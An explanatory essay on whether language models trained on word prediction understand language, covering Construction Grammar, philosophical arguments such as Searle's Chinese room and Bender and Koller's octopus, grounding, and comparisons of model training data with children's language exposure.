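# Do language models trained on prediction understand language? The evidence and construction grammarians' doubts about cognitive plausibility

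## Prediction training, constructions and the three doubts

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, get most of their ability with language from repeating one exercise over an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts a word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts itself accordingly. Large language models write grammatical prose, translate, and answer questions about what a passage means. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this amounts to understanding, partly because they mean different things by the term.

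The question matters especially to linguists who work in Construction Grammar, a family of theories on which knowing a language is knowing a large network of learned patterns. Most of these linguists think that children need no inborn grammar, so a program that learns grammar from text, with none built in, appears to support their view. Yet some of them doubt that such a program resembles a human learner closely enough for its successes to be evidence about how people learn.

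### How prediction training works

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for all" as an example. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and predicts. Most common English words stay whole, so this phrase becomes six tokens. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. The German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

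Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations, called parameters, start out random, and training sets them. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. The most widely used kind of network is the transformer, in which a component called attention lets the calculation at one position draw on tokens elsewhere in the text, near or far.

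The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, the vocabulary has only four words, and after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the text is "all". The model's error at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, which is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Psycholinguists call this quantity surprisal. If the next word had been "that", the surprisal would have been 2.53. A token with a probability of 1 would have a surprisal of zero.

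The same calculation happens at every position, and the average is the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_t$ are the tokens so far, $w_{t+1}$ is the actual next token, and $T$ is the number of predictions. Suppose the model gave "long" a probability of 0.02, "and" 0.10, "thanks" 0.05, "for" 0.60 and "all" 0.44. The first four figures are invented. The five surprisals are then 3.91, 2.30, 3.00, 0.51 and 0.82, and the loss is 2.11. On average, a model with that loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

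A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. A second procedure, gradient descent, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After this step, the model should give "all" a probability slightly above 0.44 in the same context. Because the same parameters serve every context, this also changes its probabilities for other phrases. The process then repeats with the next batch of text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding words, regardless of what it predicted. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers.

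Training uses no rules of grammar, but learning grammar helps a model lower its loss. In "The teacher who met the students ___ smart", a model that relied on the nearest noun would favour "are" and have high surprisal whenever the text had "is". Learning word meanings and facts also helps. A model can more easily continue a text that begins "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" if its parameters somehow encode that these are all flowers. Jurafsky and Martin use examples like this one to show what a model could learn from prediction, but it takes experiments to find out what a particular model has learned.

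All of this describes next-token training, the kind behind GPT, Claude and Llama. In masked-word training, the software hides some of the words and the model fills them in from the words on both sides, as a language student does in a cloze test such as "So long and ___ for all". The loss is again a negative logarithm, but only the hidden positions count. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and its relative RoBERTa learn in this way. Jurafsky and Martin explain that people use such models to turn sentences into numerical representations that another program can sort or compare, rather than to write text. The distinction matters for the evidence about grammar because all four experiments that Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, in their review of work that probed models specifically for constructions,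 used BERT or its relatives, which are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

A base model is a model trained only on prediction. It continues text, so it can seem to miss the point of a request. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train base models further. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the training text consists of instructions paired with suitable responses, and only the responses count towards the loss. Next, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred kind of response more probable. Finally, developers reward the model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

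So prediction training may not be the only reason a chatbot handles a conversation well. The linguist Adele Goldberg, a founder of Construction Grammar in its present form, thinks the later stages of training made a large difference. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024), she recalls that GPT-1 and GPT-2 regularly lapsed into incoherence, and she attributes the leap to ChatGPT largely to training on human ratings of helpfulness. She cites an experiment in which people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. That preference doesn't show that the smaller model knew more grammar.

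### What a construction is

A construction is a learned pairing of a linguistic form with a meaning or use. In *Constructions* (2003), Goldberg counts a pattern as a construction if something about its form or function does not follow from its parts or from other constructions. Many in the field also include entirely predictable patterns if speakers meet them often enough to store them. By this standard, single words and prefixes such as "pre-" are constructions, but the interesting cases are larger.

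"Give the Devil his due" is a fixed idiom. Someone who knew each of its words and the rules of English would still not know that it means acknowledging the merits of a person one dislikes. Other idioms have a slot that can be filled with different words, such as "someone's" in "jog someone's memory".

The pattern "the X-er, the Y-er" consists mostly of open slots. In "The more you think about it, the less you understand", the only fixed words are the two instances of "the", each followed by a comparative. "The" ordinarily begins a noun phrase, but "the more you think about it" is not clearly a noun phrase or a clause, and no word like "and" or "if" joins the two halves. The meaning is also peculiar to the pattern, since one quantity is understood to depend on another though no word in the sentence expresses dependence.

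The double-object pattern has no fixed words. It consists of a subject, a verb and two objects without a preposition, as in "She gave him the apple". It means transfer, actual or intended, and this is clearest with verbs that do not themselves mean giving. "She baked him something" implies that she meant him to have it, whereas "She baked something for him" could also mean that she baked it on his behalf for somebody else to eat. The transfer meaning also explains why "Liza sent Stan a book" is fine but "Liza sent storage a book" is odd, since storage cannot receive a book in the sense the pattern requires. Constructional meaning is the meaning that a pattern adds to the meanings of its words.

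The claim that a sentence pattern has a meaning of its own is contentious, and the best evidence for it comes from nonsense words. *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates* (Goldberg, 2013) reports an experiment in which people read "She mooped him something" and said what they thought "moop" meant. Sixty per cent answered "give". The others offered verbs such as "tell", which also imply transfer, at least metaphorically. In another experiment, from Goldberg's own laboratory, people read "He daxed her the norp" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. They were faster with "give" or "transferred" than with words that did not fit the pattern's meaning.

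Some linguists instead attribute the meaning to the verb. They propose a rule that turns "bake" into a second verb, meaning roughly "bake with the intention of giving", which takes two objects. Goldberg replies with sentences such as one she found on a news site, about a man who "sneezed the bullet out of his right nostril". The verb account needs a special sense of "sneeze" that means "cause to move by sneezing", and she thinks no language is likely to have a separate word for that. But she grants that individual verbs also affect which sentences are acceptable. English speakers accept "She told him the story" and balk at "She explained him the story", although the two verbs mean nearly the same, so a learner has to pick up both the pattern and its limits.

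### How people learn constructions, on the usage-based account

The usage-based account holds that people learn all of this from language in use, with mental abilities that also serve other purposes. *Language Models Model Language* (2025), a paper firmly on the usage-based side, calls these "general cognitive tools like pattern recognition and categorization". The opposing tradition, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, holds that what children hear contains too little information for general learning to extract the core of a grammar, so part of it must be innate. Both sides agree that children learn odd patterns like "the X-er, the Y-er" from what they hear, because nothing so peculiar to one language could be inborn. Constructionists such as Goldberg argue that whatever ability lets children learn these patterns should also let them learn the regular and more frequent ones.

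Frequency is central to this account. The verb "give" makes up about half of all uses of the double-object pattern in English, and according to Goldberg the pattern takes on the meaning of its most common verb. This also answers the complaint that people in the "moop" experiment merely named the verb they most often meet in that position, because on the usage-based view the pattern's meaning came from that habit.

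People keep track of much finer statistics as well. In a billion-word collection of American English, the verb "hazard" comes before "a guess" 49 per cent of the time. When Goldberg asked 20 English speakers to continue "I can't try to hazard", about half wrote "a guess". She also thinks that listeners adjust their network of constructions when what they hear differs from what they expected. This is close to how prediction training works, which explains why construction grammarians have become interested in GPT. The resemblance is limited because, as Goldberg says, people also learn from the situations in which they hear words and from what they think speakers intend.

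### Four things that "understanding" can mean

At least four abilities go by the name of understanding in this debate, and "She baked him something" can illustrate them all.

Mastery of form is the ability to tell what belongs to the language from what does not. A model shows it by giving that sentence a higher probability than "She baked something him". Researchers often test for it with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect. For example, one sentence may have "is" and the other "are" after "The teacher who met the students".

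Understanding a construction's meaning goes beyond recognizing its form. It includes knowing, for example, that the man was supposed to get whatever came out of the oven. A model might reliably pick out well-formed sentences like "The more papers we write, the more fun we have" without representing any link between more papers and more fun. Weissweiler and colleagues look for knowledge of form and knowledge of meaning separately, and ask whether a model represents that sentence as similar in meaning to "When we write more papers, we have more fun".

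Reference to the world is the connection between "baked" and baking, or between "she" and a particular woman. Grounding is anything that establishes such a connection, whether through perception, action or some other route. Researchers who study conversation, including Jurafsky and Martin, also use "grounding" in a different sense, for people signaling to each other whether they have understood.

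Understanding a speaker's intention means knowing why they said something. If the man has just moved in next door, someone who says "She baked him something" may be hinting that the listener should bring a present too. Much ordinary talk depends on this kind of understanding. As Goldberg points out, a small child who asks for a drink probably wants water, juice or milk, and an adult who asks for one at a bar probably does not. If someone says "Can you hand me the box?" in a room with two boxes, a sensible listener asks which one.

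A person can have one of these abilities without another. A tourist can understand what someone means by pointing without knowing a word of the language, and a proofreader can correct the grammar of a contract without understanding its purpose. We can therefore infer little about one ability from a good or bad result on another.

### The three doubts

In *Construction Grammar and Language Models*, Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2023) list three doubts that shape much of this debate: the amount of text that models train on, the number of parameters they have, and their lack of cognitive plausibility, meaning how little they resemble people in structure and in the assumptions behind them. The chapter, written for the *Cambridge Handbook of Construction Grammar*, came out as a preprint in August 2023 and was published online in January 2025.

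The chapter favours using language models, both to find constructions in large collections of text and as possible evidence for usage-based theories. It describes the three complaints as the most frequent criticisms from cognitive linguistics, which includes Construction Grammar, and aims to win over colleagues who share them. It names no one who holds these doubts and cites no survey, so it is unclear how many construction grammarians hold each one. Goldberg, for one, was privately sceptical that a model trained only on text could ever converse like a person, but she changed her mind when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

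One doubt concerns data, because models train on orders of magnitude more words than any person encounters. If a model needs that much text to learn the double-object pattern, its success is weak evidence that a child could acquire it through general learning from what children hear. The amount of text also raises a doubt about understanding, because a model may have seen a sentence very similar to almost any test sentence. The doubt about data has persisted since the preprint. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) opens with the complaint that most studies of how models learn constructions relied on "developmentally implausible training data", which limits what they can show about human learning.

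The chapter says little about size. The list mentions only "the number of parameters they have", and the introduction adds that the comparison is with the human brain. The worry could be that models have so many parameters that they can store what a person would have to generalize. Or it could be that parameters and connections between brain cells are too different for a comparison of their numbers to mean anything.

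Cognitive plausibility is the broadest of the doubts, and the chapter itself gives some reasons for it. Engineers designed transformers to perform well, and BERT's many attention components were not meant to model the mind. A worse problem, from a linguist's point of view, is that these models split words according to frequency statistics and ignore how the words are built. "Uninteresting" becomes "un", "int", "ere" and "sting", while "hyperactive" becomes "h", "yper" and "active". The "active" in "hyperactive" and the separate word "active" are different tokens that share no information. This is awkward for construction grammarians, because they consider a prefix like "hyper-" a construction, and the model's input has already split it in two.

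## Philosophical arguments about whether text alone can give meaning

Doubts about the amount of training text and the number of parameters might not apply to a smaller model trained on less text. But some philosophers and linguists object to prediction training on principle. They argue that text consists of marks that do not reveal what they stand for, so a system that has only text cannot learn what the marks mean, however well it predicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

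### The Chinese room

The most famous argument is much older than ChatGPT. By 1980, Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, although the story does not say so.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, denied that such a program understood anything. He imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the characters that come in, and he recognizes the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and whatever he returns answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has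 no idea that the story involves a hamburger. His argument runs as follows:

1. A program operates on symbols according to their form alone.
2. Searle could carry out any such program, and give the right answers, without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. As far as Chinese is concerned, a computer running the program has nothing that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

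Searle would not have thought it mattered that a language model has billions of parameters instead of a rulebook. He imagines a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, which the man in the room carries out by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together do.

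Many of Searle's critics reply that he is one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This argument assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person does too. Searle anticipates this objection and adds that the Chinese-processing part of him would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But rules good enough to answer any question about the hamburger story would have to keep track of burnt food, anger and unpaid bills in some form. Searle considers it obvious that this wouldn't be understanding, but his critics don't.

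Searle denies only that running the right program is sufficient by itself for understanding. He thinks that machines can understand, because brains are machines, and he leaves open whether something made of other materials could too. In a 2010 restatement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he says that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. Because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, nothing that a chatbot writes could count for or against his argument.

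### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast Searle's complaint as a question about how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads to more words that need defining. Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to perception, through stored likenesses of what the senses receive and through detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another. Unlike Searle, he thought the right kind of sensory connection would solve the problem.

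Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the worry to language models at a time when BERT and GPT-2 were the leading examples. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes people have in using those expressions:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and $M$ contains every pair $(e, i)$ in which people can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding means recovering $i$ from $e$. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window. Bender and Koller separate this from conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Someone who hears that a photographer asked a client to "do a Napoleon" has to get from the conventional meaning of "Napoleon" to a pose with one hand inside the coat. With these definitions, the argument is short:

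1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents concern something outside language.
2. Prediction training supplies expressions without the intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two sets of things match up by observing only one of the sets.
4. So a model that has had only prediction training has not learned meaning.

They illustrate it with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. Over time it learns which words appear in similar contexts and how B is likely to answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

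At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and O only has to produce the kind of thing B used to write. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to respond to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept it as a meaningful reply, though Bender and Koller say that only A gives it a meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O fails, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real objects. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of the plea.

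Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, which counts against the prediction that such a system would eventually be detected. Bender and Koller had argued that O would need to memorize infinitely many responses, since people always have new things to say. This assumes that memorizing is the only way to produce a suitable reply, but a model that has learned general patterns about sticks, ropes and bears can combine them in a situation that no text describes.

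Bender and Koller's claim about what O knows is harder to dismiss. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of O, it could not tell which one A had been writing about. They add that children do not learn from form alone either, citing an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about infants, but weaker evidence about what is possible for a learner that can extract statistical patterns from billions of sentences.

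### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice", though there is nothing they could point to as its referent, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. The argument also covers words for ordinary objects, such as "postage stamp". A country could issue stamps that were made of glass, larger than a house or purely electronic, and we would still recognize them as stamps. Nobody has considered all of these possibilities in advance, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the referents cannot fix the concept. A stamp is, roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists mainly in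 its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver".

If that is right, a model could learn a good deal of meaning from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite evidence that a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which). In another experiment, models needed only a few examples to match their colour words to actual colours. Researchers have also lined up the word representations of two languages and translated between them without being told any matching words. The third step of Bender and Koller's argument is therefore too strong, because one set can contain a lot of information about another if the second helped to produce the first.

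But a network of relations does not determine every part of meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference needs some tie to the world, such as pointing and saying "this is a cat". Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations between words could make up the whole meaning of "and" or "or", but of few other words. Piantadosi and Hill themselves treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like.

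Their view fits constructions better than it fits words for objects, such as "coconut". The pattern "the X-er, the Y-er" doesn't refer to anything in the world, and someone who draws the right conclusions from sentences of that form has grasped most of what it means. If any kind of meaning can be learned from text, the meaning of constructions should be a good candidate.

### Proofs about what text reveals

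In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues tried to work out mathematically how much meaning a learner could recover from text. They studied formal languages, such as programming languages. The learner sees expressions and can find out whether two of them are equal in a given context, much as a line of code can assert that two quantities are equal. The learner succeeds if it can build representations that match if and only if the expressions have the same meaning.

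Merrill and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn meaning from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 3" does. If values can change with context, as when $x$ stands for 5 in one part of a program and 7 in another, no algorithm can succeed for some languages. Many English expressions depend on context in this way, including "she" and "here". But the proof concerns perfect success in artificial languages, so it does not rule out a model that gets nearly all ordinary sentences right.

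*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), by Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen, gives a second proof that is more favourable to prediction training. One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. For instance, "Anna has a poodle" entails "Anna has a dog". The proof assumes that writers are truthful, try to be informative and don't waste words. It also assumes an ideal model, which has learned the exact probability of every text such writers might produce.

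Suppose that sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$. A writer who has already written $x$ gains nothing by adding $y$, just as a writer who has written $y$ gains nothing by writing it again. Entailment therefore appears in the probabilities as an equality:

$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\ \text{end})} = \frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\ \text{end})}$$

The left side compares how often writers go on from $x$ to $y$ with how often they stop after $x$. The right side compares how often they repeat $y$ with how often they stop after writing it once. Someone with only the ideal model's probabilities could use this test to find out which sentences entail which.

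Real writers repeat themselves, and real models only approximate the probabilities. When Merrill and colleagues tried the test on real sentences and models in 2024, they detected entailment well above chance, but only by running the test in the opposite direction from the theory. They suggested that people often follow a statement with something it already implies, for instance to explain it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this concrete evidence that models can learn entailment from how sentences occur together. The evidence concerns relations between sentences, so it does not show whether a model's word "dog" refers to dogs.

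### Reference without experience

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that text alone could give a model's words meaning. They accept that meaning requires reference, but deny that referring to something requires any experience of it. Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to leave tracks that look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student sends the same sentence in a text message. The student has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

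Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because his only belief about "Peano" comes from one sentence that is false of Peano and true of Gödel. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, his word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This is externalism, the view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that examining only the person who says "John is in Paris" would not reveal what "Paris" is about.

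Putnam's best-known example is a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is some other substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to different substances on the two planets, because people there learned to use it around different substances. Putnam also observed that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use both words correctly, by relying on experts who can. Applied to language models, the argument is:

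1. A word refers because of its history in a linguistic community, even if the person using it knows almost nothing about the referent.
2. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind.
3. A model that learns from the text and converses with people is part of the community.
4. So when the model outputs "Peano", the word refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen are confident of the first two premises and call the third a tricky question. To support it, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with other people. If he learned to converse through it, most of us would accept that he was talking about Peano. But Izzy has a human mind, so the comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks having a mind makes the difference.

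The strongest objection is that a speaker may need to intend a word to refer to whatever it refers to in the community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but argues that speakers' intentions help to determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some implicit intention like this, which a small child has but an ant lacks, may be necessary, and they leave open whether a language model could have it. The two sides are therefore closer than the 2025 paper's title suggests, and they differ more over the minds of models than over language.

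Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model could refer to things and still understand very little, just as Luke can refer to Peano without having any substantive true beliefs about him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human language.

### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière want more than an inherited connection. They ask how a model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, could be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. They call this the vector grounding problem. They draw on philosophical theories of how brain states can represent things, which set two main conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution or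 learning preserved it for doing so. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong, since those cells are not performing their function when an optical illusion makes them fire without an edge.

Models meet the first condition indirectly. People observe the world and write about it, and the models learn from that writing. Most people know about enriched uranium in the same way. The second condition is harder to meet because success at prediction depends only on text.

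Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer relies on human feedback. If the people who choose between a model's responses prefer the ones with fewer falsehoods, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right, and the standard of success lies outside the text. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a model has meaning, since prediction training is what made the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having meaning, and that even simple animals have meaningful internal states. Another difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, training may favour states that track opinion instead of fact.

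Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough for grounding. Researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. No one gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its internal states came to encode which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers altered those states to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a game with fixed rules is a special case, and they expect prediction training to produce such grounding only in limited domains.

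It is difficult to show that training preserved a state for a particular reason. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) examined an agent in a simple grid world and a set of word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that a particular mechanism contributed to success, but they could not establish that training had preserved it for that reason. Making meaning depend on training history also has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If an untrained model happened by chance to have the same parameters as a trained one, it would write the same things but mean nothing by them. No test of what a model writes could therefore detect grounding in this sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that they are not claiming that models understand language.

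### Images, feedback and action

Many current models are trained on images, human preferences or rewards as well as text, so not all of these arguments apply to them. Bender and Koller limited theirs to systems trained only to predict text, so it applies only to base models trained purely on text. They excluded models that also learn from reading-comprehension questions with marked answers, and allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs or from records of successful conversations. They also conceded that ordinary computer code includes tests that pair programs with the correct results, though they thought a learner would need its developer's help to use them.

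Searle's argument applies to every kind of model. He imagined himself inside a robot with a camera and limbs, following his rulebook. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either of these things and still understands nothing. Harnad would disagree, since his solution was to connect symbols to the senses.

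Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. The model CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which they think links one kind of representation to another without clearly giving either the function of tracking the world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but it learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so the body adds nothing to its grounding. Later systems, such as RT-2, did train on robotic actions, and they think success in the physical world could give these models' states new functions. This standard is demanding, because an octopus with a large supply of captioned photographs could pick out the coconut, which would answer Bender and Koller's most concrete complaint, and might still not meet it.

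In a 2025 book, Bender and Alex Hanna nonetheless say that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If they mean current chatbots, the 2020 argument cannot support this claim by itself, because it excluded models with additional kinds of training.

### Language use as the test

In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the psychologist Gary Lupyan quotes that line to reject it. He argues that knowing a language means being able to do things with it, such as working out what other people think, coordinating with them and persuading them. Critics have complained that ChatGPT cannot draw a correct syntactic tree for a complicated sentence. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old can't either, yet is a highly competent user of language. He also cites an experiment in which language models passed the Turing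 test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation.

This counts against Bender and Koller, who predicted that a system trained on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of that test, but not against Searle, whose Chinese room would pass it. Lupyan would probably not mind, since he thinks use is what matters, but he and Searle have made different decisions about what "understanding" should mean.

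Success in conversation is also poor evidence about whether text alone can give meaning. Lupyan notes that base models "make lousy conversationalists" despite all they have learned about language and the world. In his preliminary tests, they could write implausible sentences, such as one in which a cat barks at a dog, but had trouble writing ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. The ability to write these seemed to emerge after further training on quite small sets of examples, none of which involved judging grammar. In an informal experiment, GPT-5 was as good as people at writing grammatical nonsense such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". It isn't clear whether the further training adds an ability or makes an existing one usable.

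Quigley and Maynard recommend that anyone who says a system's symbols have meaning should first state their standard for meaning. The standard could be whether the symbols pick out the right objects, support the right inferences, or fit the social norms of conversation, and a system may meet one of these and fail the others. None of the philosophical arguments gives a reason to deny that a model has mastery of form, the first of the four kinds of understanding, and Searle stipulates that his room has it.

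The arguments make it plausible that text contains much of the information needed to learn what constructions mean, but experiments have to establish whether a particular model has extracted it. Externalists and their opponents could agree on every fact about a model's behaviour and still disagree about whether its words refer, because that depends on the theory of reference. Bender and Koller are right that text does not state speakers' intentions, but people routinely infer intentions from incomplete evidence, and researchers can test how well a model does this. Searle would say that a model could pass all of these tests without understanding anything, and no experiment on its behaviour could prove him wrong.

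## Training exposure and model size compared with human experience

Even if text contains most of what a learner needs to work out the meanings of constructions, a construction grammarian could object that a model gets thousands of times more language than a child hears and has billions of parameters to store it in. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues answer both objections briefly in their handbook chapter, but some of their figures need correcting, and their answer about model size is weaker than their answer about training data.

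### How much text models and children get

The chapter puts a child's exposure at 10 to 100 million words. It cites a 1992 study by Hart and Risley, who observed American families at home and found lasting differences in how parents interacted with their children. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2017 study for a similar upper limit, reporting that people learning English hear fewer than 100 million words between infancy and maturity. Neither figure covers children growing up with other languages.

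Over 18 years, 100 million words comes to about 15,000 a day, and 10 million to about 1,500. But children already speak fluently by the age of five, when a child hearing 15,000 words a day has heard only about 28 million. So 100 million words is a generous allowance for learning basic grammar.

For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the chapter gives about 410 billion tokens. Dividing that by the most a child might hear gives:

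$$\frac{410{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 4{,}100$$

With the lower estimate of 10 million words, the ratio is 41,000. But 410 billion is the size of only one of GPT-3's five text collections, a filtered copy of much of the web. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the five together contain 499 billion tokens and that training ended after 300 billion. OpenAI drew more often on the collections it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but included less than half of the web text. Without repeats, the text used in training came to roughly 240 billion tokens. The best figure for the model's exposure is 300 billion, which is 3,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

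The chapter's figure of about eight billion tokens for BERT also looks wrong. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) lists 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, or 3.3 billion in all. Splitting words into pieces raises the count, but probably not to eight billion. However, BERT went through its text about 40 times, so its total exposure was much larger than either figure.

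The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly don't publish their current training figures. One exception is NVIDIA, whose paper *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That is 150,000 times the upper estimate for a child. Someone who heard 100 million words every 18 years would need 2.7 million years to hear that much.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Multiple of 100 million |
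|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 110 million | 3.3 billion words, read about 40 times | 33, or about 1,300 counting every reading |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3,000 |
| NVIDIA's model (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 |

### What distorts the ratio

These ratios divide tokens by words. A common rule of thumb for English is that four tokens make about three words, so NVIDIA's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and the ratio falls from 150,000 to about 110,000. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how many words children encounter. Word counts are also hard to compare across languages, because a single Turkish word can express what takes several words in English. Jumelet and colleagues assembled child-appropriate text in 45 languages and matched the sizes of the collections by how much computer storage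 the same content takes up in each language.

Models' rereading of their training text is harder to allow for. A child hears most sentences once. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews human-scale models, which are trained on about as many words as a child meets, and finds that most go through their text 3 to 10 times. A model that reads 100 million words ten times has processed a billion. Organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build such models, have defended the practice by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers offer no justification for this idea. People certainly remember some of what they hear, but showing that this is equivalent to hearing all of it again ten times, word for word, would require evidence.

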